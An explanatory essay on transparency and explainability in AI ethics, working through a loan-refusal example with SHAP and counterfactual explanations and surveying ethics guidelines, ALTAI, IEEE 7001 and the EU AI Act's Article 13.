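# Transparency as an AI ethics principle: what guidelines and laws demand, and how people rank it against other goals

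## What transparency and explainability mean, and how they differ

In AI ethics, transparency is the principle that people who need information about an AI system, its use and its makers should be able to get it. Published guidelines name it more often than any other principle. Explainability is the narrower ability to give people understandable reasons for a system's output. Writers often use the two words interchangeably, which causes confusion because an organisation can explain a system's decisions without being open about it in other ways, and vice versa.

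Suppose a software firm builds a model for deciding on loans and sells it under its own name to a bank. The firm is the developer (called the "provider" in EU law), and the bank, which uses the model in its own work, is the deployer. A bank that builds its own model is both. The person asking for the loan is the affected person, who may never use the software or know that it exists. The bank wants to know how often the model misjudges borrowers and whether it still works for groups such as the self-employed. An applicant who is refused mostly wants to know why.

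### Four demands under one name

When somebody asks the bank to be transparent, the request can mean at least four things.

The least demanding kind of transparency is notice, which means telling people that they are dealing with an AI system or with content that an AI system made. One line on an application form is enough to give notice, but it doesn't tell the applicant what information the model uses.

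Documentation is written information on a system's data, design, performance, limits and intended use. Kieser, Tschisgale and Wulff (2025), in *AI-aided Decision-Making in Education*, want it to cover the training data, the training algorithm, what each part of the model does and how to interpret the outputs. The software firm could give the bank all of this information without the applicant ever learning that there is a model.

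Traceability means keeping records that let someone later reconstruct how the developer built the system and how the system reached an output. The bank keeps each application, the version of the model that scored it, and the score. Two years later, an auditor can rerun the calculation and get the same refusal. If the model is a large neural network, the auditor may still have no idea why it produced that score.

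Explanation means giving reasons. US credit law has long required lenders to give reasons to people they turn down, and the sample form in the regulation offers stock phrases such as "income insufficient for amount of credit requested". In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) point out that a lender may give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the residence was too short. A letter containing such a phrase is a limited explanation, and it need not mention a model, let alone the model's tests or records.

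So the bank can truthfully call itself transparent based on any one of these, and a critic who has another in mind can truthfully disagree.

### Interpretable models and explanations after the fact

Interpretability is how far a person can follow a model's workings directly, without a separate explanation method. Some models are readable enough that they hardly need explaining. Researchers usually break interpretability down into the three kinds of model transparency that Lipton (2016) distinguished in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), for example, still sorts models this way.

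Simulatability concerns the whole model. A model is simulatable if a person can take its inputs and parameters and work through every step to the prediction in reasonable time. Size matters more than the type of model. Lipton argues that a very deep decision tree, or a linear formula with a huge number of inputs, can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Researchers have not agreed on how to measure simulatability. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) describes a survey that showed people a formula and scored their answers to multiple-choice questions about its output, which seems a fair approach.

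A model is decomposable if a person can understand what each input, parameter and calculation means. People who praise linear models usually have this property in mind, since each weight seems to show the strength of one influence. Lipton is wary of this reading because a weight's meaning can depend on which other inputs the model includes. For example, the weight linking vaccination to flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or weak immunity.

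Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. For a linear model, developers can prove that training will settle on a single solution, even on new datasets. Deep learning had no such guarantee when Lipton wrote. The guarantee matters little to a loan applicant but is useful to a developer who retrains the model every quarter.

When a model fails these tests, developers can produce explanations after the fact, known as "post-hoc" explanations. They may train a second model to write reasons in words, draw pictures of what the first model has learned, fit a simple formula that imitates it near one particular case, or show similar past cases. These methods leave the complicated model and its accuracy unchanged, but the explanation is then separate from the model. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) says that an explanation, in the most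 common sense, is a separate model that should replicate most of the original's behaviour, which means it can misdescribe the rest. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) judged most of the methods then available to be, at best, "locally reliable but globally misleading". Lipton adds that if developers tune explanations to satisfy people, they can end up with plausible but misleading stories, much as admissions officers have cited "leadership" to explain choices that hid racial or gender discrimination.

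*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* uses the term "black box" both for models too complex for anyone to understand and for models whose owners keep them secret. Even a sum that a schoolchild could do is therefore a black box if the bank that uses it keeps it secret.

### A refused loan in numbers

Take such a sum. With all amounts in thousands, let the bank's model be

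$$\text{score} = 2 \times \text{income} - 3 \times \text{debt}$$

and let the bank approve anyone who scores 40 or more. An applicant with an income of 30 and a debt of 10 scores 60 − 30 = 30, and the bank says no. Why?

One kind of answer is feature attribution, which assigns each input a share of the output. The best-known method is SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. It borrows the Shapley value from game theory, a rule for dividing a joint gain among players. One starts from the average prediction, fills in the applicant's real values one at a time, notes how far the expected score moves at each step, and averages over every possible order. For a linear model with independent inputs all this work collapses into a short formula. The share of input $i$ is

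$$\phi_i = w_i\,(x_i - \bar{x}_i)$$

that is, the input's weight times the applicant's distance from the average. Say the average applicant has an income of 40 and a debt of 10, and so scores 50. Income then gets 2 × (30 − 40) = −20 and debt gets −3 × (10 − 10) = 0. The whole shortfall of 20 points falls on income. Debt gets nothing, even though it took 30 points off the applicant's score, because it took 30 points off the average applicant's score as well.

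The other kind of answer is a counterfactual explanation, which states what change in the inputs would have changed the result. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) introduced the idea with another refused loan, where the applicant earned £30,000 and would have been approved with £45,000. In the present example, an income of 35 would have been enough (70 − 30 = 40), as would a debt of about 6.7 (60 − 20 = 40), or an income of 32 together with a debt of 8 (64 − 24 = 40).

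Both answers are correct, but they would lead the applicant to act differently. Someone who reads the attribution will conclude that debt is not the problem and look for a better-paid job, while someone who reads the counterfactuals learns that paying off about 3,300 would have been enough. The answers differ because the attribution is calculated without the pass mark of 40, which the counterfactuals depend on. According to *Monetizing Explainable AI* (2023), counterfactuals explain a decision, whereas feature-importance methods explain a predicted score. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (2020) found the same difference in simulated loan refusals with many more inputs. SHAP ranked the loan amount as the most important factor in all four refusals the paper examined. For one of them, a request for $28,000, one of the counterfactuals showed that the same loan would have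 been approved if the applicant's income and credit history had not been below average.

Neither type is simply better. Barocas and colleagues compare counterfactuals with the "principal reasons" of US credit law and connect them to different ideas of respect. Principal reasons justify a decision by telling applicants what counted against them, while counterfactuals offer guidance for next time. An applicant who is told only the smallest change that would have led to approval may never learn that another factor weighed heavily against them in the model.

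Each method also depends on a choice, made by somebody at the bank or the software firm, that the explanation doesn't show. For attribution, the choice is whom to compare the applicant with. The official interpretation of the US rules gives two sample methods, which compare the applicant's factors with the average for all applicants or with the average for those at or slightly above the pass mark. Suppose the people who only just passed had, on average, an income of 32 and a debt of 8. Compared with them, the applicant's income lowers the score by 4 points, since 2 × (30 − 32) = −4, and the debt lowers it by 6, since −3 × (10 − 8) = −6. Debt is now the main reason given in the letter, although the formula, the applicant and the refusal haven't changed.

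Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, think the applicant should be compared with a profile close to the approval threshold, because the letter has to explain why the lender refused rather than approved the loan, and should show people where they fell short. That seems right for a loan, but not every lender would do it by default. Researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed a Shapley-based procedure for writing these letters that allows such a comparison, but they illustrated it with a much more favourable profile, at the 75th percentile on each input.

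Counterfactuals depend on what counts as the "nearest" change. Measured in thousands, the debt change is smaller than the income change (3.3 against 5). Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by how much that input typically varies between people. If incomes typically vary by 10 and debts by 4, the income change becomes the smaller one, at 0.5 against 0.83. They also recommend giving people several counterfactuals, which avoids some of the problem. But this doesn't solve another problem that Barocas and colleagues raise, that an action someone takes to change one input may also change others. A new job may raise someone's income but also reset their length of employment, and a model that counts both may refuse them again.

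Real models, unlike the toy formula, can have inputs that matter only in combination. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and heavy use of available credit add 4 points of risk, but only together. Late payments add 3 by themselves and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley rule splits the joint 4 into 2 and 2, so a letter with room for two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either half of the pair would remove the full 4 points. If the credit-use figure was a clerical error, nothing in the letter would lead the applicant to check it. A linear model cannot represent such a combination, so a linear model and a tree-based one can make identical predictions and still yield different attributions, as *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) shows. The reasons a person gets may therefore depend on which type of model the developer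 happened to choose.

### When the formula is public

The bank could instead publish its formula. On one reading of transparency that would be enough, since anyone could check any decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency that holds data on about 68 million people, is trying something similar. Its new score, which is simulatable in Lipton's terms, adds up points from twelve criteria and runs from 100 to 999. It took effect on 17 March 2026 and, according to BBVA's *The new SCHUFA score*, replaced a score built from roughly 250 data points. The agency calls it the world's first "completely transparent" credit score and promises that people can work it out themselves "without any statistical expertise".

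The new SCHUFA credit score has a public formula, but people still complained about it. *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by the federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv), draws on cases that advice centres recorded between March and May 2026. One man with more than €300,000 in available funds and no debts felt wronged by his score of 695. Another person could not see which factors had lowered their score or how to raise it, and a third asked what their flat had to do with their finances. These cases show that a public formula can leave people with unanswered questions about their own scores. However, the federation collects especially striking cases and warns that they don't indicate how common such problems are.

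Some of the complainants wanted a justification, which adding up points cannot provide. A 22-year-old can easily count the points for the age of their oldest credit card without learning why a short history should matter, and can only wait for it to grow longer. Banks also combine the score with other data, so a person can reproduce the score exactly and still not know why a particular bank refused them. The toy formula has the same gaps. To use it, the applicant needs the pass mark, the income and debt figures as the bank recorded them (including whether a student loan counts as debt), and enough algebra to solve for the missing amount.

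In *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems*, Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga (2025) draw on older literature on open government to distinguish nominal transparency, where information is available, from effective transparency, where people can understand and use it. They find that most work on explaining AI is too technical for lay people, limited to the model's inner workings, and not connected to any means of changing the outcome.

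Lenders have their own objections to publishing, mainly that it would reveal trade secrets and help borrowers game their scores. The worry about gaming has some basis. Lipton notes that borrowers can improve their debt ratio by requesting higher credit limits without changing their spending, which raises their score but not their ability to repay.

### What a clear explanation leaves hidden

In the reverse case, the bank keeps the formula secret but tells the applicant that with an income of 35, they would have got the loan. This explanation is true, short and useful, but the applicant can't learn from it which past loans the developer used to set the weights, whether those borrowers resemble today's applicants, or how many people the model rejects who would have repaid.

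An invented school example from Kieser and colleagues shows how much transparency and explainability can differ. A system predicts which of 1,000 students will fail a physics exam, and it is right 93% of the time. It flags 80 students, of whom 30 fail, and misses another 20 who also fail. The school could give every flagged student a clear and accurate account of why the system flagged them, but no student would learn from it that 50 of the 80 were going to pass. That figure describes the whole group, so it belongs in the system's documentation.

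Discrimination is hard to detect from single cases for the same reason. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from earlier grades, an entrance exam and race, using data known to produce bias against black students. They then looked for changes to the inputs that would give each student an average predicted score. For black students, these counterfactuals included a change of race to white, which is good evidence that the model treated those students differently because of race. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant, since it describes only some of the ways in which the result depends on the inputs. Wachter and colleagues considered large-scale statistical analysis a better tool for finding systematic bias than explanations of individual decisions.

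### How the words shift between sources

Researchers disagree about how these terms relate. Lipton treats interpretability as the broad category, which includes transparency and after-the-fact explanations. Kieser and colleagues, in a passage meant to clarify the terms, wrote that Lipton made explainability the broad category, and later added a note saying they had misread him. In a second note, they acknowledged that a definition they had given for explainability was originally a definition of interpretability. Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act*, complain that the EU's AI law uses transparency, explainability and interpretability interchangeably, and they expect the ambiguity to create legal risk for companies. Yet their own short paper defines interpretability in two ways, first as a model's capacity to capture cause and effect in a form people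 readily understand, and then as the extent to which experts can understand its outputs. In research on human–computer interaction, a "transparent" program is often one whose workings the user never notices, which is close to the opposite of what the word means in ethics guidelines.

From here on, transparency is the broad term and covers notice, documentation, traceability and explanation. Explainability is the ability to give understandable reasons for an output, by any method. Interpretability applies to models that people can follow directly, so the toy loan formula is interpretable, but a large neural network with an explanation tool attached is not. Responsibility, which many sources call accountability, concerns who answers for a system and bears the consequences of its errors, and is separate from transparency.

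## What published AI ethics guidelines ask of developers and deployers

Companies, governments, professional bodies and campaign groups publish AI ethics guidelines that set out how people should build and use AI. Most are voluntary. In *Artificial intelligence ethics guidelines for developers and users*, Ryan and Stahl (2021) found that the guidelines ranged in length from one page to more than 260, and in tone from "must do" to "if possible". Almost all call for transparency, but they differ widely on what organisations should disclose and to whom.

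### Counting 84 guidelines

In the best-known count of AI ethics guidelines, Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) found 84 documents. No complete database existed, so they searched in stages. They found 27 documents through four web pages that collect links to guidelines, and 28 more through six Google searches for phrases such as "AI principles" and "ethical AI". They found another 17 by following up references, and the last 12 by watching for new publications until 23 April 2019. To qualify, a document had to come from an institution, refer to AI in its title or description, and express a moral position on what people ought to do. It also had to be in English, German, French, Italian or Greek.

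One researcher then gave every relevant passage in the documents a short label, or "code". This produced 3,457 codes, of which 1,180 concerned ethical principles. Two researchers sorted those 1,180 codes into eleven broad principles. Five principles appeared in more than half of the 84 documents, and none appeared in all of them.

| Principle | Documents (of 84) | Kinds of code grouped under it |
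|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 | 8 |
| Justice and fairness | 68 | 16 |
| Non-maleficence (avoiding harm) | 60 | 9 |
| Responsibility | 60 | 4 |
| Privacy | 47 | 2 |

The eight codes under transparency are transparency itself, explainability, explicability, understandability, interpretability, communication, disclosure and "showing". A document that only calls for chatbots to identify themselves therefore counts towards the same total as one that calls for companies to publish their source code. Traceability has no code of its own, and Ryan and Stahl, who reuse these headings, put it mostly under explicability.

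The documents agree much less about what to disclose. Depending on the document, a company should disclose its use of AI, its source code, how it uses data, the evidence for using AI, the system's limitations, the relevant laws, who is responsible, how much it invests in AI, or the likely impact. Some documents call for explanations in non-technical terms, which suit lay people, and others call for explanations that a human auditor can check. The usual reason given for disclosure is to reduce harm and improve AI. Other reasons are legal requirements and public trust, and a few documents connect transparency to democracy and public participation.

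Jobin and colleagues also noticed that data protection authorities and non-profit organisations mainly propose audits, while most of the technical solutions come from the private sector. These preferences match each group's interests fairly closely, since a company can apply a technical solution by itself but an audit gives outsiders access.

Transparency is also common in later guidelines. Fernholz and colleagues checked 43 further documents and found it in 95% of them. In their own survey, Germans ranked transparency below responsibility and privacy.

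### Why the count is not a ranking

The counts record only whether each guideline mentions a principle, so they can't show that the people who write guidelines care most about transparency. Suppose two guidelines discuss privacy for ten pages and recommend transparency in the last line, while a third discusses only transparency. Transparency would score three and privacy two, although privacy takes up most of the text.

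The list of 84 counts some organisations more than once. It includes three annual reports from the AI Now Institute, two editions of the same IEEE report, and two documents each from Microsoft, IBM and Intel. The United States and the United Kingdom together account for 34 documents, and no African or South American country issued any. Removing the repeats might not change the order much, but 73 out of 84 does not measure the world's opinion.

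Transparency probably appears in more guidelines than privacy partly because it is a broader category. Breadth can't be the whole explanation, since justice and fairness includes twice as many codes as transparency and still comes second. Jobin and colleagues mention a more convincing explanation, that transparency may be a "proethical" condition, meaning it helps or hinders other principles without being an ethical principle itself. People who worry about discrimination, accidents or who pays for accidents all need information about a system, so they have a reason to include transparency in their guidelines even if none of them would put it first.

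Other reviews identified different core principles. Hagendorff (2020), in *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, compared 22 guidelines and found that accountability, privacy and fairness each appeared in about 80% of them. He treated these three as the minimum requirements. His results differ from those of Jobin and colleagues partly because he counted transparency and explainability separately, while they combined them. Fjeld and colleagues (2020), in *Principled Artificial Intelligence*, sorted 36 documents into eight themes. Fairness appeared in all of them, privacy and accountability each in 97%, and the combined theme of transparency and explainability in 94%, which is one document fewer.

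So the order of the top principles depends on which documents a reviewer picks and how the reviewer separates one principle from another. Jobin and colleagues criticize the guidelines for leaving unclear which principle should take priority and how to resolve conflicts between them. To learn what people would give up for transparency, researchers have to make them choose between it and other goals.

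### The demands on developers and on deployers

Ryan and Stahl tried to turn principles into instructions by compiling what 91 documents tell organisations to do, 82 of them from the earlier review. They mapped these demands without endorsing them. Most of the demands are addressed to "AI organisations" in general, without separating those that build a system from those that use it. The lists below divide the demands by who is likely to hold the information, and add the transparency principles of two international bodies. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, adopted its AI principles in 2019 and revised them in 2024. UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted its recommendation on AI ethics in 2021.

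Developers should:

- document how the system reaches its decisions, in enough detail for an outside auditor to reproduce them
- record where, how and when they collected, cleaned and analysed the data
- be able to explain what data goes in, what comes out, what the algorithm does and what it is for
- say so where better performance comes at the cost of explainability
- describe possible flaws and harms without jargon and, under the OECD principles, help people understand what the system can and cannot do
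- show their code of ethics to public authorities, to organisations that use the system and, where possible, to the public

Deployers should:

- state why they use AI and what benefits and harms they expect from it
- tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, which under the OECD principles includes employees at work
- monitor whether the outputs are accurate, and allow independent reviews
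- under the OECD principles, give affected people plain information about the data, factors or logic behind an output, where this is feasible and useful, and enough information to challenge it
- under the UNESCO recommendation, tell people when AI has informed a decision about them, give reasons for decisions that affect their rights, and let them turn to a member of staff who can review and correct the decision
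- reconsider whether to use black boxes at all in fields such as health care, criminal justice and welfare

Whether deployers can do what the guidelines ask depends heavily on what developers have done. A bank that buys a loan model can tell applicants that it uses one, but it can't explain the factors behind a refusal if the software firm never documented them. Few of the demands in the compilation deal with passing this information from developer to deployer. The demand about codes of ethics mentions organisational users, but a bank needs documentation of the model more than it needs a code of ethics.

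Ryan and Stahl classify some demands oddly. They list the demand that AI systems collect little or no personal data under "disclosure", though most people would call it privacy. They also list the demand that explanations of individual decisions be free and easy to use under fairness, though most people would call it transparency. Any count of principles depends on many such decisions.

Many of the demands are also conditional. An organisation should explain its technology "whenever possible", or give information where "feasible and useful", and the organisation usually decides what is feasible. Some flexibility is reasonable, since nobody needs an explanation of how a spelling checker works. For a loan, however, the bank would have to pay for the explanation and would also judge whether it is feasible.

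### The EU expert group's guidelines and checklist

*Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, published in 2019 by the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, includes transparency as one of its seven requirements. The requirement covers "the data, the system and the business models", according to a passage quoted in *Transparency*, from PANELFIT, an EU-funded project on data ethics and law. Business models are an unusual inclusion, but a loan applicant, for example, might want to know whether the bank earns more from people who repay late.

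The group divided transparency into traceability, explainability and communication. For traceability, organisations should document the data, how they gathered and labelled it, the algorithms, and the system's decisions. PANELFIT reprints the reasoning that these records let people find out why a decision was wrong and prevent future mistakes, and make audits and explanations easier.

The group uses "explainability" to cover both the technical process and the human decisions around it, such as whether to use the system for loans at all. When a system significantly affects someone's life, that person should be able to demand a timely explanation suited to their level of expertise. Communication includes notice, as described in the previous section. AI systems should not pass themselves off as human, and organisations should tell people about a system's capabilities and limitations.

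To make the requirements usable, the group turned them into a list of questions. According to the European Commission's 2020 announcement, more than 350 stakeholders helped test an early version, and the group presented the final one on 17 July 2020. *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020) is a self-assessment for developers and deployers, and its transparency section has the same three parts.

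The traceability questions are the most concrete. They are whether the organisation can trace which data the system used for a particular decision and which model or rules led to it, and whether it logs the decisions. The bank in the loan example could answer by trying to trace the decision on an old application. The communication questions are whether chatbot users learn that they are not talking to a human, and whether the organisation has told users about the system's purpose, criteria, limitations and error rates.

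The only two questions on explainability are whether the organisation has explained the system's decisions to users and whether it keeps asking them if they understand. The second is a good question because it tests the explanation on its audience. But a loan model's users are the bank's loan officers, so the bank could answer yes to both questions without explaining anything to an applicant. The 2019 pilot version came closer to covering applicants, with a question on whether the organisation had considered other audiences, such as third parties or the general public.

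ALTAI has no pass mark, and organisations don't have to show their answers to anyone outside. Insight Centre's *How to complete ALTAI*, the help page for the online version, says that results and recommendations are "confidential and available to you only". This probably makes the answers more honest, but it also means that a bank can rate its own transparency without its customers seeing the result. The pilot version carried a warning, reproduced in *Considerations in assessing trustworthy AI*, that completing the list is "not evidence of legal compliance".

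Trainers still use the seven requirements. Prégent and Grinbaum (2026), in *Developing Competency in AI Ethics*, built three-hour training sessions around them for engineers, ethics reviewers, policymakers and students. Participants work through a realistic case. They identify the ethical issues, match them to requirements, choose measures and then look for conflicts between the measures. Their checklist has three questions on transparency:

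- If people labelled the training data, has the project documented how it selected them and what qualified them?
- If the system learned without such labels, are there procedures for explaining its outputs, including unexpected ones and those in which it has low confidence?
- Has the project described its tests well enough for others to reproduce and trust the results?

These questions concern documentation and explanation, and are much closer to an engineer's work than those in ALTAI. None of them covers notice, which appears under human agency in the accompanying collection of measures. These include reminding users at set intervals that they are dealing with an AI system and telling them when its outputs are meant to influence them. Under human oversight, the organisation should explain any restrictions on what the system will do and give users a way to contest them. Under robustness,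 the system should display a confidence score with each suggestion. In the loan example, this would show the loan officer which refusals to check again.

Prégent and Grinbaum want participants to weigh such measures against each other, because a measure that helps meet one requirement can undermine another. Audit logs, for example, make it easier to hold someone responsible but create a privacy risk.

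Critics of checklists object that people tick the boxes and believe they have dealt with the ethics. Prégent and Grinbaum reply that their list is deliberately incomplete and that groups have to argue about it. They haven't yet tested whether their training changes how anyone designs a system. In their pilot sessions, lawyers tended to start with privacy and discrimination, engineers with robustness and safety, and policymakers and people from civil society with discrimination and well-being. No group is reported as starting with transparency. These are only impressions, but they fit the idea that people value transparency mainly for what it makes possible.

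### A template for explanations

A software team can't work to a requirement such as "the system must be transparent", because nobody can tell when the team has met it. In *Transparency and Explainability of AI Systems*, Balasubramaniam, Kauppinen and colleagues (2022) looked for more precise requirements in the guidelines of 16 organisations. Most of the organisations were Finnish, and many had published their guidelines after a national "Ethics Challenge" in 2018. They included consultancies, software firms, telecommunications companies, a retailer, a bank and two public bodies. Fourteen of the 16 had a guideline on transparency, and 13 of these treated explainability as part of it.

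Two researchers separately coded the text word by word and sorted what they found into four components: who receives the explanation, what it covers, in what situation they need it, and who or what gives it. The organisations said a lot about the first two. Seven wanted to explain their AI to customers and four to users, while developers, employees and business partners were each mentioned once. The topics included the system's purpose, its inputs and outputs, the data, its limitations, and whether the AI decides or only recommends.

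The guidelines said less about the other two components. Several organisations mentioned explaining the system while it is in use, but only a few mentioned explaining it during building, testing or auditing. Only two considered who would do the explaining, and both had software in mind. The guidelines rarely mentioned people who are affected by a system without being customers or users, though one organisation wanted to tell everyone its system might affect, directly or indirectly, what the system was for.

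Balasubramaniam and colleagues put the components into a one-sentence template, modelled on the "user stories" that software teams use to describe features. For the loan model, it could read: "As a refused applicant, I want an explanation of the factors that lowered my score in the bank's loan model, from a loan officer, when I receive the refusal." An auditor would need another sentence: "As an auditor, I want an explanation of which data and which version of the loan model produced a score, from the bank's records, when I review an old refusal."

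Both sentences come under transparency, but they create different work. The bank needs an explanation method and staff who understand it for the applicant, and complete logs for the auditor. Writing the sentences down lets a team estimate what each will cost, assign the work and check later whether it was done. The template also makes omissions easy to see, such as when a team has written ten sentences for developers and none for applicants.

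But the template has no field for quality. The bank could still choose whom to compare the applicant with, and thereby decide whether the letter gives income or debt as the main reason. The team would have to specify the comparison in the requirement, so somebody has to know that there is a choice.

An extended version of the study, *Transparency and explainability of AI systems* (2023), tried out the components and the template in interviews and a workshop with practitioners from the software company Solita, and drew up a set of good practices from the results. Even so, the 16 guidelines are evidence of what organisations want to be seen to value. Balasubramaniam and colleagues acknowledge that guidelines do not necessarily reflect what happens inside the organisations that publish them.

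### IEEE 7001 and its levels

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a large professional body that also writes technical standards, went further and drafted a standard for grading transparency. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes the draft, which defines transparency as the transfer of information from a system or its designers to a particular group of people. The information has to be honest, relevant to the causes of what the system did, and in a form its recipients can understand. A truthful file of raw numbers would therefore not meet the definition for a loan applicant, though it might for an engineer.

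The standard has a separate scale from 0 to 5 for each of five groups. Four of the scales match the demands in the previous section fairly well. The general public gets notice, since at level 1 a system has to identify itself as autonomous. Safety certifiers get documentation, accident investigators get traceability, and users get explanations. The fifth group, lawyers and expert witnesses, draws on what the other groups receive and may also want evidence about the company, such as an assessment of ethical risks.

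In *Mind The Gap*, Schor, Norval and colleagues (2024) give the levels for users from an August 2021 draft, which they found essentially the same as the published standard for their purposes. The levels for accident investigators come from Winfield and colleagues' abbreviated version for robots.

| Level | Users | Accident investigators (robots) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Little or no transparency | None |
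| 1 | Accessible information on general principles, with scenarios | A device that records the robot's surroundings before and during an accident |
| 2 | Interactive training material | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, commands and movements |
| 3 | A brief, immediate explanation of what the system has just done | A log in a standard format that also covers high-level decisions |
| 4 | A brief, immediate explanation of what it does in a given situation | A log that also contains the reasons for those decisions |
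| 5 | A continuous explanation that adapts to the user's needs and context | Tools for visualising the log |

Each level for investigators includes the ones below it, so a robot at level 4 also meets levels 1 to 3. The levels for users are not cumulative, so a designer may offer interactive training instead of a manual. For users, level 3 requires a robot to have a function that answers "why did you just do that?", and level 4 requires one that answers "what would you do if…?". The abbreviated version did not yet define level 5 for users.

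An assessor checks whether each feature is demonstrably present or absent. Winfield and colleagues give the example of a fictional company that wants to sell a robot vacuum cleaner to hospitals. The company aims for levels 1 and 2 for users, with a manual and an interactive online guide, and level 3 for accident investigators. It also has to justify not aiming higher, and it decides that a log of the robot's reasons would add little because the robot doesn't learn and has only a few behaviours. The requirement to justify this choice seems to me the best feature of the standard, because organisations rarely have to explain in writing why they are not being more transparent.

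Winfield and colleagues expect a company to choose its levels after assessing what harm the system could do, so the highest levels are not always the right ones. They warn that more transparency can expose personal data, weaken security or make people trust a system too much. Some of the higher levels also required techniques that were still being researched when Winfield and colleagues wrote.

The standard has no separate group for people affected by a decision, but its appendices use the word "users" broadly enough to include them. In one scenario, a loan company wants to explain its credit scoring to applicants, and the standard recommends levels 1 to 3 for users.

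Schor and colleagues presented that scenario, and another about moderating online videos, to designers of such systems, including engineers and product managers. They surveyed 40 designers and interviewed 22 of them. Each interviewee saw one scenario and one of the three levels. Four found the level appropriate, 11 found it appropriate under certain conditions, and seven did not find it appropriate. Most understood the wording, but over half thought it told them too little to build anything. One engineer, given level 1, wanted to know who the users were, what they needed to know and whether they preferred reading or watching videos. He concluded that he couldn't say whether a system met the level.

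That is a serious problem for a standard meant to make transparency testable. It is easy to check whether a data recorder exists, but whether information is "accessible" depends on the reader. The interviews were few, and most interviewees worked in France. They saw only short extracts from a long document, so they may have judged the standard more harshly than a team that had time to study it. They were not opposed to its aim. In the survey, 30 of the 36 people who answered the question agreed that designing transparency for users is important, and 23 of 36 found it difficult.

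### Agreement without commitment

Transparency may be popular as a principle because it is vague. A bank that only prints one line about AI on its application form can endorse it without changing anything. Mittelstadt (2019) argued in *Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI* that agreement on such broad terms can hide deep disagreement about what they require. Jobin and colleagues also mention the suspicion that some companies publish guidelines to avoid regulation. Their results support at least Mittelstadt's argument, since 73 documents that share the principle differ on whether it calls for source code, a warning about limitations or a list of investments.

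Defenders of principles can reply that principles were never meant to be the last step, and IEEE 7001 is their best example. Two editions of IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* are among the 84 guidelines, and transparency is one of its general principles. According to the AI Standards Hub, IEEE set up the working group for the standard in direct response to a recommendation in that document. IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* traces the work to an ethics initiative that began in 2016, so it took about five years to go from a general principle to a scale with levels. The EU has since turned some of the same demands into binding duties for developers and deployers.

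A vague principle can lead to a precise requirement, and people had to agree on the principle first. But very few of the 84 documents have led to anything like a standard, and a voluntary standard works only if people use it. Of the 22 designers whom Schor and colleagues interviewed in late 2021, 18 used no standards when designing the parts of a system that users see, and ten did not seem to know what an official standard was.

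IEEE 7001 also largely leaves organisations to decide how transparent their systems should be. A system complies if it reaches level 1 for just one of the five groups, so a robot maker could comply by supplying a user manual. Winfield and colleagues therefore consider a bare claim of compliance misleading, and want companies to publish the level reached for each group.

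## What the EU AI Act requires: instructions for use, notices and labels

The EU's AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, turns several of these voluntary demands into law. It sorts AI systems by risk and bans a few uses, such as recognising employees' emotions at work. Systems for screening job applicants or assessing creditworthiness are legal but "high-risk", and their developers and deployers have extensive duties. Those who develop or deploy chatbots, image generators and a few other kinds of system have lighter duties to provide notices and labels, whether or not the system is also high-risk.

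### Instructions for use

Article 13 of the Act deals with what the developer of a high-risk system tells the deployer. The developer has to make the system "sufficiently transparent" for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. It also has to supply instructions for use that deployers can understand. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 13*, these instructions must contain at least:

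- the developer's identity and contact details
- the system's intended purpose
- how accurate, robust and secure the system proved in tests, and what could change that
- known or foreseeable circumstances, including foreseeable misuse, in which it could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights
- where applicable, what the system can do to help explain its output, and how to interpret that output
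- when appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups of people
- when appropriate, what input data it needs, or other relevant facts about the data used for training and testing
- any changes to the system that the developer planned from the start
- the measures for human oversight, including technical aids to interpreting the output
- the computing resources it needs, its expected lifetime and its maintenance
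- where relevant, how to collect, store and read its logs

A bank that buys a loan model would learn from such instructions how often the model misjudges borrowers and, if the software firm thinks it appropriate, how well it works for the self-employed. The demands Ryan and Stahl compiled mostly left out this handover of information from developer to deployer. Much of the list resembles the questions in ALTAI, but the firm has to give its answers to the bank instead of keeping them to itself. The lawmakers' reasoning, set out in the Act's preamble and reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 72*, is that some systems are opaque and complex, and that deployers need to understand a system's strengths and limitations to meet their own duties.

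Article 13 doesn't prescribe a method of explanation. The firm could supply a formula that people can read, attach SHAP or counterfactuals to a neural network, or perhaps do neither. It has to describe the system's means of explaining its output only "where applicable", so a firm whose model has no such means could argue that it has nothing to describe. The bank must still be able to interpret the output, but that may not require knowing the reasons for it. If the firm states in the instructions that one in five past borrowers with a score of 30 failed to repay, a loan officer can interpret a score of 30 without knowing how the model arrived at it. If the firm attaches SHAP, the list doesn't expressly require it to tell the bank whom the tool compares applicants with.

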